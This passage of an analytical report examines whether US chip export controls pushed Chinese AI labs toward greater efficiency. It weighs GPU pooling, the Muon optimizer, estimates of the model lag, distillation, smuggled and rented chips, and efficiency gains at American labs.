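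This works only if switching is fast, and starting up a 13-billion-parameter model used to take up to 27 seconds. Most of that time was spent preparing the software rather than loading the parameters. Aegaeon prepares the software once and reuses it for every model. It also manages the GPU's memory itself and moves KV caches in and out while the GPU is doing other work. These changes cut the switching time by up to 97%, to less than a second. Separate GPUs process users' prompts, so a long prompt does not delay answers already in progress.

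In tests on 16 H800s, Aegaeon served up to seven models per GPU. Its advantage depends on having spare time before each token is due, and it disappeared when the researchers required a token every 0.02 seconds.

### What the 82% saving covers

In a trial on 47 models, Aegaeon cut the number of Nvidia H20 GPUs Alibaba needed from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%. Alibaba Cloud (2025) confirms that its commercial service uses Aegaeon's core technology.

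The 47 models in this trial together received fewer than two requests per second, at the reported average rate. One copy of each would fit on 104 GPUs. Alibaba had been using more than 11 times that many, and with Aegaeon it still used twice the 104 to cope with surges and failures. Much of the saving must have come from removing spare copies that sharing made unnecessary.

The GPUs had been busy between 13% and 34% of the time, and this rose to 48%. That increase, at most 3.6-fold, doesn't fully account for the 5.6-fold drop in the number of GPUs. Batching may explain the rest, since a GPU that answers several requests to the same model at once gets more done in each busy second.

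Aegaeon makes use of idle GPU time, so it can do little for a GPU already busy with a popular model or a training run. If it saved 82% of the GPUs that Alibaba reserves for rarely used models, it would free about 14.5% of the 30,000 and increase the number available for popular models by about 18%. The full saving could be somewhat larger, because popular models also have spare GPUs for sudden surges, but Alibaba can make this saving only once.

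### Whether scarcity explains the two cases

Moonshot's use of Muon is reasonable evidence that scarcity encourages labs to adopt new methods. In 2025 Wen and colleagues described Moonshot's K2 as the notable exception among large models, most of which still used AdamW. A lab that cannot buy more chips has a strong reason to try a method that might save hundreds of thousands of chip-hours.

However, DeepSeek was also short of chips, yet it kept AdamW for V3 and switched to Muon only with V4 in 2026. In a shortage, a failed run also uses up a larger share of a lab's compute, which is a reason to stay with a familiar method. Moonshot also had unusual expertise. Jianlin Su, who helped adapt Muon, had earlier invented a widely used method for encoding each token's position in a text.

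Even if the shortage led Moonshot to adopt Muon, Muon offset only a modest part of it. An eightfold shortage of chips is a loss of three doublings. A 1.9-fold gain makes up about a third of those doublings, and a 1.1-fold gain about 5%. Any advantage over rivals was also temporary, because Moonshot published its code. PyTorch, the standard software for training AI models, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of scaling the updates. Nvidia has adapted its own training software to support Muon and reports that training is almost as fast as with AdamW on its GB300 chips, which American labs can buy freely.

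Xiang and colleagues say they built Aegaeon to lower operating costs, a reason that applies to any cloud company with idle GPUs. Yu, Qiao and colleagues work on a similar problem in *Prism*. Most of them are at American universities, although the team includes staff from ByteDance and Alibaba. A shortage should give a company more reason to put idle chips to use, because it cannot easily buy more. Yet more than two years after the controls began, Alibaba was still using over a thousand GPUs to serve fewer than two requests per second. Either its shortage was not severe in this part of the business, or a shortage alone was not enough to make the company fix the problem quickly.

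## How Chinese labs stay months behind with far less compute

Latent attention, Muon and Aegaeon each save compute in one part of a company's work. To judge how well Chinese labs do overall, we need to compare Chinese and American compute with the gap between the two countries' best models. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View made this comparison in May 2026, after Azhar spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies with other AI writers and researchers. The title of Huxiu's Chinese translation of their article, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), likens Chinese AI to Toyota's victory over Detroit.

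Every AI lab told the visitors that it was short of compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. Yet the labs' models were only months behind American ones. Azhar and Petrovic concluded that export controls had forced the labs to become unusually efficient, much as expensive steel and scarce capital once pushed Toyota into lean manufacturing.

### The Exponential View estimate

By Azhar and Petrovic's figures, the United States had three times as much deployed AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much at the start of 2026. At the end of 2025, Chinese labs had about as much as American labs had two years earlier. Azhar and Petrovic also assume that half of China's compute goes to inference, so the amount left for training matches the American level of mid-2023. If both countries used the same methods, Chinese models should be at least two years behind.

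DeepSeek puts the actual lag at three to six months, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency that tests AI models, puts it at eight months. Because the lag is shorter than the labs' compute would suggest, Azhar and Petrovic infer that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

A short calculation gives figures close to that range. If the United States has eight times China's compute, and two years ago had what China has now, American compute grew about 2.8-fold a year. Eight months ago it was half its present size, or four times what China has now. A Chinese lab that matches an American model from that time therefore does so with a quarter of the compute. If the lag is only three months, the American lab had 6.2 times as much compute as the Chinese lab.

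This calculation assumes that companies in both countries split their compute between training and inference in the same way. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice the total for the main Western providers. But their translators point out that the Chinese government's figure for March was 140 trillion a day, or about 4,300 trillion for the month. If the government is right, Chinese labs may have had more compute left for training than Azhar and Petrovic suppose, which would make it less surprising that they are only months behind.

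### How much ordinary progress explains

The bigger problem is that the estimate holds training efficiency constant over time. A Chinese lab that finishes a model today can use what the field has learned in the eight months since an American lab finished a similar one. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves 3.3-fold in eight months. That accounts for most of the fourfold advantage and leaves a factor of only 1.2.

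We can also calculate how far behind a lab should be if its methods are exactly as good as its rival's. Let G be the compute gap, g the yearly growth of the rival's compute and a the yearly gain in efficiency. The rival's effective compute then grows by a factor of g × a each year, and the lag in years is

L = ln G / ln(g × a)

If the compute gap is eightfold, compute grows 2.8-fold a year and efficiency improves sixfold a year, L is 0.73 years, or about nine months. Without any gain in efficiency, L would be two years, which is why a lag of only months seemed puzzling. The table repeats the calculation for several rates of progress and shows how much more efficient Chinese labs would need to be than American labs to achieve the lags that CAISI and DeepSeek report.

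| Yearly efficiency gain | Expected lag with equal methods | Advantage needed for an 8-month lag | Advantage needed for a 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 4.0× | 6.2× |
| 2.7× | 12 months | 2.1× | 4.8× |
| 6× | 9 months | 1.2× | 3.9× |
| 9× | 8 months | 0.9× | 3.6× |

If CAISI's figure is right, Chinese labs may be about as good as American ones, with an eightfold shortage of compute putting them only eight or nine months behind because the field moves so fast. If the lag is three months instead, they are several times better, or something else is helping them.

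Even if Chinese labs' methods are only as efficient as their competitors', scarcity may have helped, because their methods might have been worse without it. If Liang was right in July 2024 that Chinese labs needed two to four times as much compute for the same results, they have caught up considerably since. Catching up would also explain why the lag did not obviously increase as the compute gap grew from threefold to eightfold. The formula gives a lag of nine months both for a threefold gap with methods a third as efficient and for an eightfold gap with equal methods. Scarcity could have helped these labs catch up faster, but so could experience, since most of them were only a year or two old in 2024.

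Azhar and Petrovic also cite prices. DeepSeek charged $0.43 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro. Anthropic charged 11 times as much for input and 28 times as much for output for Claude Opus 4.6, which Azhar and Petrovic consider comparable in some respects. The Chinese lab Z.ai claims a gross margin of 50% on GLM-5, so low prices do not necessarily mean that Chinese labs sell at a loss. But prices are a poor measure of efficiency. Anthropic has said that it loses revenue because it lacks compute, and that shortage gives it good reason to charge more.

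### Measuring the lag

The answer depends heavily on the size of the lag, which DeepSeek puts at three to six months and CAISI at eight. Neither source is neutral, since DeepSeek benefits from seeming close to the frontier and CAISI belongs to a government that wants its controls to work. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* agrees with DeepSeek's estimate, while Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says only that top Chinese models trail by several months or more. Amodei put the lag at seven to ten months for DeepSeek's V3 at the end of 2024. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months.

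All such figures depend on the choice of benchmarks. A lab can tune its models for well-known benchmarks and so look closer to the frontier than it is. Azhar and Petrovic warn that scores may be a poor measure of how well a model does real work.

### National totals and single models

A country's total compute is also a poor guide to the size of its best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or try out as many new ones.

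At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, pre-training V4-Pro would take about 7 million chip-hours. Kok and colleagues report that the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that Chinese companies would be able to use the equivalent of about a million H100s in overseas data centers alone by the end of 2026. If all those chips could work together, they would finish the pre-training in about seven hours.

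A compute shortage therefore mainly affects experiments rather than the final run, since AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. China's compute is also spread across more labs. Azhar and Petrovic count five labs that dominate training compute in the United States, while in China even the payments company Ant and the food-delivery company Meituan train their own models. A typical Chinese lab's disadvantage in experiment compute is thus probably more than eightfold, which makes a short lag harder to explain.

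Epoch AI adds that compute-rich labs can also afford to hire the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. This makes a Chinese advantage hard to explain by talent alone, though DeepSeek's record shows that it still has some very good engineers.

### How much of the shortage the controls caused

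Chinese labs have less compute partly because they have less money, so export controls explain only part of the gap. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together, these figures imply a 6.4-fold compute gap, with lower spending accounting for two doublings and the controls for about two thirds of a doubling. By the formula above, the 1.6-fold loss of compute from the controls adds about two months to the lag.

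Brookings blames limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. But spending partly depends on the controls, because a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. Azhar and Petrovic note that Chinese AI startups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States, but they still consider the controls the real constraint. DeepSeek's year-long wait for Huawei chips, despite its billions in new funding, supports their view.

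The share of the loss that is offset depends heavily on the size of the loss. If scarcity caused all of the 1.2-fold advantage in the table, that advantage would offset about 40% of a 1.6-fold loss (measured in doublings, as before) but only 9% of an eightfold one.

### Distillation

A developer short of compute can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The American model solves a hard problem once, and the Chinese team keeps the answer for training.

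In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

American companies allege distillation on a far larger scale. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and that OpenAI accused users connected to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 46 billion tokens, or 0.3% of what it used to pre-train Kimi K2. That can't replace pre-training, but it is a lot of data for post-training,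 given that DeepSeek began R1's training with only a few thousand readable examples.

In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three quantified how much distillation contributed.

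Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that copying can't explain most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers and labs everywhere distill from each other. The number of papers is evidence that China has plenty of capable researchers, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved by training on the outputs of American ones, since a lab can both do original research and distill.

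Events in late 2026 provide better evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to stronger American safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed that lab's work too, and that it had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta. The delays and Moonshot's switch suggest that neither lab could easily do without answers from American models. However, both sources are anonymous, and a lab that is running late may prefer to blame its rivals.

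Distillation is in one sense a response to scarcity, but it offsets a compute shortage only while someone else trains a stronger model. A lab can use it to follow the frontier closely, but it would be much less useful for getting ahead.

### Smuggled chips

Official figures may also understate how much compute Chinese labs have. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s, or somewhat more computing power if many of the chips are newer.

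Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026.

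Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, which would need perhaps 0.4 gigawatts. The public figures for 2026 therefore support less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private sources. Large-scale smuggling looks very likely to me, but only because no simpler explanation fits those prices, and its exact size is far less certain.

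Even a million smuggled H100s would not change the expected lag much. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. If those data centers hold a million H100s, as the Institute for Progress projects, the total is equivalent to about 3.3 million H100s. If that total leaves out smuggled chips, adding a million would shrink the compute gap from eightfold to about sixfold and the expected lag from nine months to eight. The smuggled chips could matter much more to the labs that have them.

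### Rented chips

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips rented overseas were decisive in developing Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot. If so, Kimi K3 is a weaker example of innovation under scarcity than a model trained only on chips its lab could buy in China.

Azhar and Petrovic's figures already account for data centers in Malaysia and Singapore, so rental does not explain why Chinese models are better than those figures predict. If Chinese labs lost the 30% of their compute that they rent, an eightfold compute gap would become 11-fold, and the expected lag would grow by about a month and a half.

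### The advantage of following

A lab that follows can also skip much of the leader's research. When OpenAI released o1, other labs learned that training a model to reason at length was worth the compute, and DeepSeek had its own version within months. If most compute goes to experiments, as Epoch AI says, knowing which experiments succeed may save a lab more compute than any single efficient method.

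Chinese labs also learn quickly from each other. Azhar and Petrovic say the labs compete fiercely but also regularly publish their work. Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant all adopted DeepSeek's latent attention, the first within about a year. Several labs told Azhar and Petrovic that they accept a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. Labs with such a rule can run fewer experiments, but they give up many small gains that a richer lab could test and combine.

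Following others takes fewer resources than leading in any field with public results, whether or not chips are scarce. This explains why a lab can stay close behind, and why doing so is weak evidence that it could lead with the same compute.

None of these sources estimates how much each possible cause contributes to the gap, which would be hard to do because the causes overlap. A lab that distills will seem to train more efficiently, and one with smuggled chips will seem to have needed less compute than it used. If the lag is eight months and progress is sixfold a year, so little is left to explain that distillation alone might account for it. A three-month lag leaves room for several causes, including real Chinese advantages in efficiency.

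### Two restrictions at once

Since November 2026, the United States has been taking away two of these supports. The new rule on overseas data centers took effect on November 19, just as American labs were making their models harder to distill. If scarcity drives enough innovation, Chinese labs should be able to adapt without falling much further behind.

The companies themselves do not expect that. On November 18 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to advanced compute could make a future generation of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he told investors, Kok and colleagues report. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for data centers.

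Alibaba is still assessing the effects of the US curbs, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Its other resources include the AI chips it designs and its capital spending, which it raised by 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter to September.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents compute abroad to train its models. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost this access entirely, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. This suggests that Moonshot doesn't expect algorithmic innovation to fully make up for the lost compute. It is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

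All three companies would like the rule relaxed, so they have a reason to stress the damage. However, Tencent and Alibaba were speaking to investors, who dislike hearing about delays. Suppliers and lenders are also acting as if the rule will have an effect. At least two companies that build Nvidia servers have suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia, and bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. According to the Business Times, the rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in the weeks to late November, and Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

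Z.ai has so far responded with GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model released on November 23. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Z.ai must have developed the design before the rule took effect, so the rule did not prompt it, though earlier shortages may have. Having fewer parameters is also more certain to reduce a model's memory use than its computation, because the model can run the same layers several times.

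### What would count as evidence over the next year

Models released this winter will provide little evidence about whether innovation offsets scarce compute, because labs trained them largely on compute they already had. Existing data centers also have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licenses. Moonshot's Kimi K4 is the first useful case, and on the company's usual schedule it would come out around the turn of the year. If K4 appears by early spring and is as close to the frontier as K3 was, that would support the claim that innovation offsets scarcity, provided Moonshot lost its overseas compute. A release in the summer or later would weaken that claim.

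The national lag is a slower but more informative test. Between 2023 and the start of 2026, the compute gap grew from threefold to eightfold. If it grows by the same proportion again, it will be about 21-fold at the end of 2027, or 30-fold if Chinese companies also lose the 30% of their compute that they rent. With equal methods and sixfold yearly progress, the formula gives a lag of 13 months in the first case and 14 or 15 in the second. If CAISI still finds a lag of eight months, Chinese methods would have to be three to five times as efficient as American ones, unless hidden chips or distillation made up the difference.

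The gap may not grow that fast. AI Futures Project expects it to stay about the same, assuming the United States closes loopholes and China expands its own chip production. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on compute and distillation, says such controls could secure a commanding lead by 2028. According to the introduction to Azhar and Petrovic's translated article, Anthropic means a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, but its forecast is close to what the formula gives without any extra Chinese innovation.

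A change of one or two months in the gap would prove nothing, because DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates already differ by more than that. Comparisons should use the same agency's tests throughout. It would also help to compare labs, as Hanlon compared types of machinery. Z.ai has switched on part of a data center that runs on Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends on rented chips, and both face the same safeguards against distillation. If Moonshot falls behind much more than Z.ai does, the likely cause is lost compute. If both fall behind equally, distillation probably mattered more.

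The clearest evidence that algorithmic innovation offsets scarcity would be a leading Chinese model that needed far less compute than the normal trend predicts, from a developer that discloses how much it used and on which chips. If Chinese labs stay close only while they can replace what they lost with smuggled servers, servers rented in Europe or new sources of answers from American models, export controls will have failed for reasons that have little to do with algorithmic innovation.

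## Efficiency gains at American labs with plentiful compute

If a shortage of chips makes labs invent better methods, labs that can buy chips freely should improve their methods more slowly. American labs are the obvious comparison group because they had nearly eight times as much compute as Chinese labs at the start of 2026, and no export rule stops them from buying more. If their methods improve just as fast, scarcity explains less of what Chinese labs have achieved.

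The estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year is based on the most capable models. At the end of 2025, the twelve highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's capability index all came from American companies. The sixfold rate therefore mostly reflects progress at labs that the embargo doesn't restrict.

### Training runs under 10^26 FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. But he also calls compute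 perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

The largest American cluster already had 200,000 H100s in early 2025. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, that many chips would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. Anthropic could presumably have trained larger models, but it found better uses for its compute.

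Kaplan's figure also makes it less surprising that Chinese labs are so close to American ones. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train V4-Pro, so a Claude model just under the threshold used about ten times as much, and many Claude models used considerably less than that. Anthropic's number includes reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek's leaves out. Anyone who assumed that American runs were far larger than this has overestimated how efficient Chinese labs must be.

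Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but McCandlish was arguing for stricter regulation of models above 10^25 FLOP, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers. If he is right about its efficiency, one of the world's most efficient labs can legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

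Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He guesses that new methods in 2026 made Anthropic's pre-training about three times as efficient. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not said which algorithms produced which gains, so outsiders cannot check his estimate.

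Earlier data seem to contradict Kaplan. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the benchmark scores of 809 models to their training compute, release date and developer. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the best model of 2023 and the best of early 2025, while methods shared across the field improved only 7.5-fold.

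But their data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. The best model they include is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which by an outside estimate was trained with 10^27.6 FLOP, or 40 times Anthropic's threshold. Claude models trained with far less compute have since overtaken it. Compute may well have driven progress at the frontier until early 2025, and algorithms since then.

### What a loss curve can show

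Kaplan was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

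OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

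A falling loss does not by itself mean rising efficiency, because it tracks effective compute, which grows with hardware as well as with better methods. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 in June 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 later that year. On the curve that Moonshot fitted for Muon, where loss is proportional to C^(−0.052), this corresponds to

(0.250 / 0.237)^(1 / 0.052) ≈ 2.8

times as much effective compute. Anthropic could have got there with methods 2.8 times as efficient, with a run 2.8 times as large, or with some of each. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is simply Fable 5 with more training, in which case the drop came mostly from hardware.

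Opus 5.5 is better evidence of efficiency because it belongs to a smaller class of model than Fable, yet in September it reached a loss of 0.243, lower than Fable 5's. Better methods are the most likely reason, though very long training could also explain it. Raschka wants the curve plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, which would settle such questions. Neither lab has published that plot.

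Loss also misses everything that happens after pre-training. The table sets it beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using figures from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
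| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. Those gains required compute, both for reinforcement learning and because reasoning models write many more tokens per answer. Kaplan warns in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because each lab uses its own data and units.

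Even the shape of the trend in OpenAI's figures may be misleading. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the figures do not correct for this. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend in 2026 is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Improvement in capability scores did not speed up as much as improvement in loss, and researchers disagree on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

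The loss curves therefore don't give a yearly rate of efficiency gains to compare with China's, but they show that pre-training at both American labs improved quickly in 2026, when the labs had more chips than ever. This is some evidence against the view that abundant compute makes labs complacent.

### Smaller models and falling prices

Small models are another sign of efficiency. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, one of its largest models, in February 2025. Six months later, GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, scored 139.8 on Epoch AI's index, against 137.2 for GPT-4.5. The margins of error overlap, and GPT-5 nano, unlike GPT-4.5, reasons before it answers, but it is still impressive for such a small model to match such a large one. GPT-5 mini, the next size up, scored about as high as the version of DeepSeek-V3.2 released the following month.

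Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute a major developer had used to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This minimum fell 50-fold in about two years, from 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 for an Nvidia model. However, Nvidia made its model by shrinking a larger one, and the Nvidia figure excludes the compute used to train the original.

Prices are easier to observe than compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected data on the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which carry little markup because anyone can host them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining decline was about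 threefold a year.

The threefold figure does not describe American labs alone, because many of the best open models in those years were Chinese. Closed models, which are mostly American, fell in price slightly faster, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to competition reducing profits. Prices at American labs have kept falling since. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* presents GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Price cuts are weaker evidence than the small models' scores, because a company can cut prices without improving its methods.

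### Why a lab with plenty of chips wants efficiency

Suppose an American lab has 800,000 chips and a Chinese lab has 100,000, and both find a way to do the same work with 10% fewer. The American lab frees 80,000 chips, worth about $1.4 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour. The Chinese lab frees 10,000. If export controls make compute 60% more expensive in China, as AI Futures Project estimates, those chips are worth about $280 million a year, so the American lab has five times as much to gain from the same research.

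Here Acemoglu's market size effect outweighs his price effect. The two labs would have equal incentives only if a chip were worth eight times as much to the Chinese lab. That is possible if the lab needs more chips to survive and cannot get them at any price, but Chinese companies seem to pay a much smaller premium.

An American lab can use the chips freed by efficiency gains to serve more customers or to expand its next training run. Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling efficiency raises capability by about as much in a small run as in a large one. But the increase is worth more to the leading lab, because it brings capabilities that no competitor can sell yet. Several American labs are close together at the front, so each risks falling behind if it ignores a method that a rival may already be using.

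McCandlish also expects AI systems to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs do not grow much. Those systems also need chips, so a lab with more chips can run more of them.

### Scarcity relative to ambition

American labs consider themselves short of compute. Anthropic has said that it loses revenue because it lacks compute. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was out of GPUs and would offer GPT-4.5 to subscribers of its most expensive plan first. A month later he announced temporary limits on ChatGPT's image generator while engineers worked to make it more efficient. In this small case, scarcity led to efficiency work at one of the richest labs in the world. If all labs are short of compute, scarcity may drive innovation at American ones too.

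A lab faces absolute scarcity when it cannot get more chips at any price, because of a law or because nobody can make them, and relative scarcity when it can get more chips but has even more uses for them. An embargo moves a lab toward absolute scarcity, although smuggling, renting and Huawei's chips have kept Chinese labs from reaching it. American labs face relative scarcity most of the time, but they come close to absolute scarcity for a few months when demand jumps faster than suppliers can deliver.

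Labs stay short of compute relative to what they want to build even as they get richer, because they spend their efficiency savings on more ambitious models. Gundlach and colleagues found that while a fixed level of capability gets five to ten times cheaper each year, the cost of running the best models rises three- to eighteenfold, because the models are bigger and reason for longer.

The objection is correct, but it leaves the scarcity argument much weaker. If every lab that wants more chips counts as short of them, then scarcity exists without an embargo and cannot explain why one lab is more inventive than another. For the argument to hold, a more severe shortage must produce more innovation than the ordinary one. The American evidence suggests that ordinary competition and demand are enough to drive rapid efficiency gains.

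### Whether any comparison isolates the embargo

Mertens and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by estimating how efficiently each developer turns training compute into benchmark scores. The table converts their estimates into efficiency relative to DeepSeek. The last column covers only models above the median in training compute among major developers.

| Developer | Country | All models | Large models |
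|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | US | 5.9× | 7.0× |
| OpenAI | US | 4.6× | 4.2× |
| Anthropic | US | 3.8× | 2.4× |
| Microsoft | US | 27× | 1.3× |
| Google | US | 2.7× | 1.1× |
| Meta | US | 2.1× | 0.1× |
| DeepSeek | China | 1× | 1× |
| 01.AI | China | 10× | 0.6× |
| Alibaba | China | 3.1× | 0.2× |

Nothing here suggests that developers under the embargo are more efficient, but the individual numbers are very uncertain. Alibaba looks three times as efficient as DeepSeek in one column and a fifth as efficient in the other. Within a single company, models near the top of the range are 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. The figures for closed American labs also depend largely on outsiders' estimates of their training compute. If outsiders overestimate it, as McCandlish says they do for Anthropic, those labs are even more efficient than they appear.

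Even precise estimates would not show the embargo's effect, because the data begin in October 2022, the month of the first broad controls, and include almost nothing from before them. The method also assigns each developer one efficiency level for the whole period, and there were too few models to test whether that level changed. Better estimates of the yearly rate of efficiency gains would help, but Tadepalli notes that existing ones differ by an order of magnitude, which would hide a twofold difference between two countries.

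Chinese labs also face other pressures that came with the chip controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that limits on chips and uncertain access to American models may together have made locally run models more valuable in China. A Chinese lab might build small, efficient models because its customers cannot count on access to Claude or GPT, even if it has all the chips it wants. Differences in funding, distillation and the advantage of following other labs also complicate the comparison with American labs.

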